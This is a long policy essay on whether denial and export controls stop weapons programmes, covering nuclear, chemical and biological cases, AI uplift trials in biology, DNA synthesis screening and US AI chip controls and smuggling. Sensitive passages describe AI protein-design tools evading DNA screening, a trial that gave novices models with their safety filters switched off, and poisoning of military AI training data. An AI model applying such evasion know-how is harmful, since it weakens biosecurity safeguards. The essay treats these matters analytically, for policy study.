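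Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also argue that haste may weaken the forces it is meant to strengthen. Commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack, such as tampering with the data that a developer collects for training. Errors also build up when one system relies on another. The paper describes how Israeli forces in Gaza used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted messages when choosing targets, although such models were known to be poor at Arabic. Another Israeli system estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, and so missed children without phones. Newer models probably translate better, but tampering is likely to remain a danger for longer because it doesn't depend on the model being weak.

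Even if the memorandum describes the incentives correctly, following it may leave both countries worse off than an agreement would, as happens to the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Any agreement would need limits that a rival can check, such as the ban on small armed drones that Lamberth and Scharre suggest.

The argument from strategic advantage is also compatible with a good deal of prevention. Someone who accepts it must reject restraint that binds only their own side, but can still support denying technology to rivals and terrorists. The memorandum, for example, lists America's lead in AI computing among the advantages to exploit, and chip controls are meant to preserve that lead.

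### Who keeps the technology

Restrictions divide the world into those who may have a technology and those who may not, and the first group usually writes the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India never joined, and the senior official Jaswant Singh defended its 1998 nuclear tests in an article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

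States that did join the Non-Proliferation Treaty complain instead that they have kept their promise not to build the bomb, while the treaty's five nuclear powers have not kept theirs to work towards disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state took part. The nuclear suppliers had already made the grievance worse in 2008 by letting India buy civilian nuclear technology, a benefit that other states had earned by giving up the bomb.

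Defenders of the nuclear order can answer that even an unequal rule benefits a weaker state if it keeps the bomb from that state's neighbours. Most of the states that complain have stayed in the treaty, and those that voted for the ban want the nuclear powers to disarm, not every state to have the bomb. But leaving the treaty would hurt them, so staying doesn't prove they are content. Unfairness can also make a restriction less effective, because a government that resents the rules has less reason to accept stricter inspections or to help enforce the rules against others.

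Advocates of open-weight AI models make a similar complaint about companies. In an open letter of July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that if all the leading models were closed, a few large firms and America's adversaries would have them, while start-ups and universities would not. Meta had commercial reasons to argue this, as it didn't want to depend on a competitor's model. But the academics Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to concentrate the market. They add that only researchers inside the few permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

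Kapoor and Narayanan also question whether such restrictions are legitimate. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, estimates of catastrophic AI risk are beliefs of this kind, because they are based on neither similar past events nor a precise model. They are most suspicious of measures that rest on predicted harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypass the legislature. They ask anyone who proposes such measures to say where they would stop, and whether they would also ban open models or restrict where AI researchers may travel.

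The demand for well-founded estimates is fair, but it applies to both sides. A government that allows the release of a model is also guessing how dangerous it is, and people who never agreed to the risk may suffer if the guess is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that open models, which help to spread power, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still promote open models, but cautiously, and be ready to change course. This advice is hard to follow because a release can't be undone.

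Belfield's chip agreement and tiered access for vetted researchers are also ways to share the benefits of AI without publishing weights. Publishing weights doesn't distribute power evenly either, since the firms with the most chips can run the most copies. Critics can reply that the governments and companies already in the lead will probably still decide who qualifies for the chips or the wider access.

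Khlaaf and Myers West focus on who decides how much risk is acceptable. They start from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Starr distinguished measuring a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding how much of it to tolerate, which in a democracy is a job for the public and its representatives. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly what people accept from everyday risks. Engineers must then show that a particular system stays within its limit in a particular use. Under one common standard, the most demanding class of safety equipment may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

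In the paper's account, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced this procedure with a looser one while keeping its vocabulary. A "safety case" used to be a documented argument that a system meets a set limit in a specified use. AI developers now use the term for arguments that a model will not, for example, cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe. General tests of what a model can do replace tests for the specific task. Claims about a race with China and threats to humanity's existence are then used to justify putting such systems into military use before they meet the older standards. The developers, who profit from the sale, end up deciding how many deaths are tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that the United States developed its methods of risk analysis during a nuclear arms race, so competition with a rival is no excuse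 for dropping them.

The Department of War's memorandum, issued months later, supports the arms-race half of this argument, as it states that delay is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The half about existential risk has weaker support. The memorandum does not mention existential risk, and some of the people who worry most about extinction, such as Barnett and Scher, want to halt frontier AI everywhere. Fear of catastrophe and fear of China can lead to opposite policies, although one company may appeal to both fears.

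Attention to future catastrophes can also leave present harms unregulated. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers have concentrated on whether AI might help someone build weapons of mass destruction and neglected how armed forces already use it for surveillance and targeting. Their example is an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no existing model met that threshold, so the order did not cover the military uses already under way.

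The same paper goes too far in calling it futile to keep model weights secret because attackers can reconstruct a model by studying its answers. A rival can train a model to imitate another's answers, but the imitation may lack some of the original's abilities. The paper also proposes restrictions of its own. It asks policymakers to consider removing personal data from the material used to train commercial models, and keeping military AI separate from those models. It disagrees with other supporters of prevention about what to restrict and whose conduct to treat as dangerous.

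### The questions in dispute

Values account for some of these disagreements, such as how much liberty to give up for safety. The rest depend on four questions of fact:

- Does denying equipment stop weapons programmes or only delay them? The case for export controls is much stronger if many buyers give up than if determined ones nearly always succeed within a few years.
- Can governments control AI as they have controlled uranium and centrifuges? Much depends on how long chip controls can hold while training gets cheaper and China tries to build its own supply chain.
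- Do norms bind when a weapon is useful? Stigma may have held back only governments that saw little advantage in the weapon. In that case it will do little to limit military AI, which armed forces expect to be decisive, and the argument for keeping ahead of rivals gains force.
- Does firms' restraint survive competition? A company that withholds a model or refuses a contract may set an example, or it may simply lose the business to a competitor. If competitors usually step in, caution norms need the backing of law.

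## Whether denying equipment stops weapons programmes or only delays them

If export controls stop weapons programmes, states that get sensitive technology from abroad should end up with weapons more often than similar states that don't. Political scientists have tested this mainly on nuclear weapons, which have the most complete records. But only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so no statistical method can give a firm answer.

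### Foreign help with the bomb

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and recorded which received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help making a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant that could produce such material. Power reactors and scientific exchanges did not count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons during the period, and three of those nine (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such assistance.

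Israel shows how much such help can achieve. In 1958 its nuclear programme consisted of a commission and a small research reactor. France then built a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. The United States opposed this, but by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far Israel had got, it had few ways left to intervene.

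Kroenig used a hazard model to estimate how various factors change the chance that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, he found that sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 per cent, to about eight times what it would otherwise be. When he compared the recipients only with non-recipients that resembled them on these measures, the increase was more than 1,200 per cent.

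These figures are very imprecise. Kroenig's standard error for the first implies that the true multiple could be anywhere from just over 2 to about 28. Even a large relative increase can leave most recipients without a weapon. Of the twelve recipients, China, Israel, Pakistan and, more recently, North Korea got the bomb, and the other eight never did.

Selection effects may inflate the result as well. A government that asks for a plutonium plant is probably more interested in a bomb than one that doesn't, and matching countries by wealth and rivalries can't fully remove that difference. Kroenig's best answer is to compare only the 18 states that had weapons programmes, since all of them were interested to some degree. Assistance still raised their yearly chance of success by 338 per cent, to a little over four times what it was without help, although the plausible range runs from barely any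 effect to a factor of 17.

Some of the coding is debatable too. Kroenig says Egypt failed to get nuclear weapons because the Soviet Union and China refused to help it, yet his table lists Egypt as a recipient of sensitive help because of French assistance in 1980. His model records only whether a country ever received such help, so it counts that assistance the same as all the help France gave Israel at Dimona.

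He also found that a country that made its own steel and had a large electricity supply was about thirty times as likely to get the bomb in a given year as a similar country without them. This result is less encouraging for export controls, because suppliers can withhold a plutonium plant but can hardly keep a country from industrialising.

### Civilian nuclear trade

Most nuclear trade is officially for civilian purposes. Fuhrmann (2009) argues in *Spreading Temptation* that this trade still spreads weapons, because a country that has trained nuclear scientists and run reactors can expect a weapons programme to cost less. He tested this statistically with data on civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries. His companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), describes a data set of more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000.

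Fuhrmann found that even nuclear assistance that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. The link was strongest for countries that also faced military threats. He concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof", and that suppliers should reconsider how much they give.

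In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) counts reactors instead of agreements and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor, so the agreements may reflect a government's ambitions more than its capabilities. Miller lists 28 countries that had finished or begun building power reactors and did not pursue the bomb. The energy programme came before the weapons programme in only five cases (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor by the time the weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

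| Country's situation, 1954–2000 | Chance of starting a weapons programme, per year |
|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. When Miller allowed for differences such as wealth, industry and security threats, he found no significant link. That doesn't rule one out, because the 0.51 per cent represents about four programme starts in 780 yearly observations, and an analysis with so few cases could easily miss a real effect.

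Miller thinks that nuclear energy programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but that politics cancels out the advantage. Reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and they make a country dependent on imports. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government that started a weapons programme could therefore lose the fuel for its power stations.

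If Miller is right, refusing civilian trade could backfire, because suppliers can't threaten to cut off a country they have never supplied. But his argument gives no reason to sell plutonium or enrichment plants, since the buyer would then no longer depend on imported fuel. Suppliers need different policies for the two kinds of assistance, and the evidence for withholding this sensitive kind is much stronger than the evidence for refusing other civilian trade.

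### Centrifuges without imports

Controls on sensitive equipment can only work if states need to import it. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form to concentrate the isotope that bombs require. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now build the basic 1960s version without foreign help or controlled materials.

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former US State Department adviser, studied about twenty centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* (2014) that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up with the former state of the art. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very limited staff and technical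 resources, which many developing countries could now match. Jenkins gives a slightly different count from the same research in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reporting that 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help.

A small centrifuge plant is also hard to detect from a distance. Kemp therefore wants governments to put less effort into controlling technology and more into addressing the threats and ambitions that make states want the bomb.

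Kemp's and Kroenig's findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kemp's evidence is about what states can do and Kroenig's is about what they have done. Pakistan might have succeeded without foreign help and still have saved years by accepting it. Kroenig's finding about industrial capacity even supports Kemp, since it suggests that foreign help matters less as a country's own industry grows.

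Kemp's list of successes includes Sweden and Italy, which were rich, well organised and eventually content to go without a bomb. The countries that worry suppliers most are often less capable. Kemp says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their institutions could not run a research programme, and that export controls made these weaknesses worse. Kroenig reports that Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991 and failed at one after another, in a programme that cost billions of dollars.

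Kemp would keep the controls because they make it harder to build better centrifuges and to reach a bomb by other routes, such as plutonium. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds that a state working alone has to spend time solving problems that a supplier would have solved for it. On this view, controls delay a weapons programme, and the length of the delay depends on which state is running it.

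### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan's smuggling network is the best-known failure of nuclear export controls. In the 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands and took them to Pakistan. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology spread from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kroenig dates these transfers to between 1987 and 2002. China also gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a weapon design in the 1980s. Export licensing cannot prevent transfers like this, because the supplying government has itself decided to make them.

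Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the network slowed its customers down. The stolen plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they were for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped its own simpler design to follow them and had to change its enrichment plans. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two.

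That comparison probably exaggerates the damage. Montgomery also blames Pakistan's weak industry and the rivalry between its uranium and plutonium programmes, which would also have delayed a simpler machine. Pakistan still assembled its first weapon in about 1990, according to Kroenig.

The delay in Libya lasted until the country gave up its programme. Libya began receiving enrichment technology from Pakistan in 1997, along with a weapon design, but could not use it. Khan said that Libya and Iran lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Libya got used and broken parts, and nobody in the country had the experience to tell why something didn't work. In 2003 Western governments intercepted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and later that year Libya gave up its programme.

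Export controls deserve only part of the credit. Montgomery suggests that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, in which case it would have been willing to trade it away anyway. But the restrictions had forced Libya to buy from smugglers, who were easier to watch than an ordinary supplier would have been. American and British intelligence knew about the shipments by 2000 and had penetrated the network thoroughly enough to track the parts on the BBC China from the factory. What they learned about the machines later helped saboteurs damage Iran's centrifuges.

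North Korea avoided most of this. It chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward, although it has probably made the arsenal larger since.

A side effect of controls is that more capable states learn to do without imports and become harder to monitor, whereas a state that can't make its own parts has to smuggle them and risks exposure.

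### Chemicals for Iraq and for a sect

Chemical weapons are easier to make than nuclear ones, and many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. In March 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Western European firms had supplied much of what Iraq needed to make them. The United States restricted exports of several of the chemicals that month, and in 1985 the Australia Group began to coordinate such controls.

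Iraq nevertheless went on using chemical weapons until the war ended in 1988, and in March of that year killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. The controls came after Iraq had working factories, and they did not cut off all its supplies. A Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, kept selling chemicals to Iraq for years, and in 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The controls did not stop Iraq's weapons programme, though it might have made more weapons without them.

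The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo didn't need to import much because it bought chemicals and equipment inside Japan through companies it controlled. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo underground in 1995. An expensive plant meant to make sarin in very large quantities never worked properly, and the sect prepared the batch for Tokyo in a hurry because it expected a police raid. Export licences did not affect the sect's purchases inside Japan. Sellers might have had more effect by asking why a religious group's companies wanted such goods.

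### Skill and organisation in biology

Aum also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows its attacks with them killed nobody. *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with imprisoned members. The sect had plenty of money and several trained scientists, and the police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation. But its leader, Shoko Asahara, chose people for their loyalty, and they worked in secret without outside experts to correct their mistakes. The sect's chemists coped with these conditions better than its biologists did.

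The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found similar problems in much larger programmes. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she interviewed scientists who had worked on Soviet and American biological weapons. Much of what they knew was tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Living organisms vary and react to small changes in their surroundings, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. When the Soviet Union moved production of one weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, staff there needed several years to get production working, even with the documents and help from specialists from the older sites.

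She argues that organisation matters as much as individual talent, because the knowledge is spread across a team whose members have to share their mistakes. This is difficult in secret programmes, where managers keep groups apart to limit what any one person can reveal, and scientists then repeat errors that colleagues have already corrected. Terrorist groups face the same problem with far fewer people.

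This weakens the case for equipment controls in one way, because a buyer who gets everything on the list will often fail anyway. But it also makes modest controls more useful than they look. A group struggling with unfamiliar work loses more from a missing part or a poor substitute than an experienced team does. Kemp saw the same pattern in Libya.

This reassurance has limits. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main cases are state programmes that wanted large, reliable stocks for war, which a person trying to start an epidemic would not need. Tacit knowledge is also no obstacle to people who already have it, such as the trained biologists who make up about half of the likely attackers in Righetti's model.

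### Novices in a fully equipped laboratory

AI systems might replace some of this experience by answering a beginner's questions as a patient colleague would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this idea, the randomised trial by Active Site whose results forecasters had been asked to predict. The participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory near Boston. They worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, and the virus they produced was harmless.

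The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biological questions switched off. The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, as did five of the 76 without it.

The trial also shows that equipment alone does little for a beginner. Every participant had a fully equipped laboratory and access to the right materials, which they had to pick from a longer list, yet 94 per cent didn't finish. But nine novices finished within eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues didn't make anyone obtain the materials or set up the laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

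AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the procedures, the group got further, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main comparison.

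Over the eight weeks, participants who had the AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool. The models often gave wrong answers in a task that required working with DNA sequences, and a novice was unlikely to notice.

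The headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The trial rules out a dramatic effect from those models on those users, but not a moderate one.

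It is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants did most of their work before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Newer models make fewer mistakes, specialised biology tools have appeared, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

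Later evidence is more worrying, though it comes from easier conditions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial in a physical laboratory with models from 2026. Until someone does, the earlier trial supports little more than the view that practical skill was still a serious barrier in the summer of 2025.

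### Tests of DNA screening

AI can supply knowledge but not DNA, so companies that make DNA to order are a natural place for a control. Researchers can directly test whether these companies' screening works, something they can do for few other questions in this field.

For *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tested how well companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The customer was a real biosecurity organisation, which may have reassured some of the sellers. Still, screening is meant to catch fragments of this kind, and the disguises were simple. The test is better evidence of how carelessly companies applied the checks in 2023 than of what careful checks could achieve.

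AI creates a harder problem, because design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that screening software doesn't recognise it, though it may still work the same way. In a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used freely available tools to design more than 70,000 such variants of 72 harmful proteins, working only on a computer. Four screening programs could not reliably detect the corresponding DNA sequences.

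The researchers treated this like a computer security flaw, telling the developers of the screening software and working with them on a patch before publishing. The patched programs caught, on average, about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The paper leaves out details that would help someone repeat the evasion, and researchers who want them must apply to a biosecurity organisation.

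The remaining 3 per cent is hard to interpret. Nobody made the proteins, so the estimate of which variants would work comes from software, and many may not work. An attacker would face the same uncertainty and would need to order and test several, risking detection each time. But the patch protects only companies that have installed it, and only against the design tools that the researchers tried, so screening needs continual updates.

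### The law on screening

No general legal duty to screen DNA orders appears to be in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so most screening is voluntary. Many of the large suppliers belong to a consortium that has agreed to screen orders.

The US government has used its research funding to encourage companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded scientists were to buy only from companies that did so. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Even a strict framework would not apply to buyers without federal funding. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would close that gap by having the Department of Commerce require companies to screen orders.

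Britain published voluntary screening guidance for sellers and buyers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose screening duties on sellers of DNA sequences of concern and of benchtop synthesisers. These duties will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

A law in one of these places would push a determined buyer towards companies elsewhere. It would still catch a buyer who doesn't know which companies skip the checks, and denial has worked best against careless or inexperienced attackers.

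## Whether advanced AI chips and models can be kept from dangerous users

Export controls have worked best against inexperienced buyers such as Libya. The American chip controls instead target China, which has money, capable engineers and its own chip industry. Washington has also changed the controls so often since October 2022 that there is no settled policy to test.

### Four years of changing rules

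The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the condition on connection speed, so any sufficiently fast chip needed a licence. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) describes two other changes. A limit on "performance density" stopped buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one, and the rules now applied to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they took delivery.

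The third round of rules, issued in December 2024, covered memory and chip-making machines and was meant to limit China's ability to make advanced chips itself. It also added over 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. A month later the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for large shipments to most of them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

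Trump has gone back and forth on individual chips. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require export licences. The department relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports itself, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power.

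In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more capable H200. The chip belonged to the Hopper generation, which was no longer the newest, but IFP, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Each chip had to pass tests in the United States and was subject to a 25 per cent tariff, and China could get at most half as many as American customers did. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell chips.

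Many of the H200s never reached mainland China. The US government cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy them, but the firms held back on guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials reportedly feared that chips routed through American territory for the tariff might contain hidden vulnerabilities. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to late October, then announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping them.

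Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule restricting this. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

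The rule may be open to challenge in court. The law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), points out that the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over such rentals.

### Enforcement and Congress

Two cases dominate the known smuggling. In the larger one, prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia later counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

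Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive who, according to American officials, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after the White House intervened. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them, and told senators that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

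Accounts of Huang's earlier closed testimony differ. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says he conceded that Nvidia chips had reached China. But according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks, who was in the room, said Huang accepted that American AI chips had reached China and did not specifically mention Nvidia's.

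Several lawmakers want to add new controls to the annual defence bill. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four proposals, none of which was law at the start of December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over changes to export rules, making it harder for a president to loosen them.
- The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are and report suspected diversion.
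- The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing advanced chip-making machines in China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing power.

Nvidia has already said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. On-site checks would still matter, but the Chip Security Act leaves them optional. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March offers "periodic" audits as one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, rightly objects that an owner who expects an audit can prepare for it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out dummy servers to fool auditors.

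### How many chips got through

Sales of smuggled chips aren't publicly reported, so researchers start from known cases and estimate how many remain undiscovered. Epoch AI did this in two ways, counting in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

Epoch AI's first method estimates how many chips were diverted from the legal supply chain. The alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025 add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the total, with a middle guess of about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

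The second method uses the market inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in 2024, which it put between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from a few hundred to about 12,000. After allowing for buyers who smuggle chips for themselves, it arrived at about 700,000.

Combining the two, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The table gives each median in H100-equivalents, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

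| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed from its method. About nine tenths of the computing power in the alleged diversions also comes from the allegations about Supermicro and Megaspeed, and no court had ruled on either when Epoch AI published. The detection rate matters even more, since lowering it from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the estimate by eight.

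Trade statistics provide a separate clue. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is more than the total for all the H20s that China imported legally before the April 2025 ban, about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Large numbers of chips have clearly got past the controls. The controls have still made chips more expensive, since smuggled ones can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers of smuggled chips are also unlikely to be able to get Nvidia to repair them.

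### How short of chips China is

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate of these would raise it to about 8 per cent.

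Nobody knows what China's share would have been without the controls. Before them, Nvidia made a fifth to a quarter of its data-centre sales in China, which suggests that the controls have cut China's purchases to half or less of what they would have been. But American companies have since spent so heavily on data centres that China's share would probably have fallen anyway.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power in two ways. One analyst counted shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and rented foreign chips, and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI services need and reached 2.8 million, without having seen the first result. He warns that both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

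Chinese factories fill little of the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) describes Huawei's chips as prone to defects and spread across many AI developers, which makes it harder to train a very large model.

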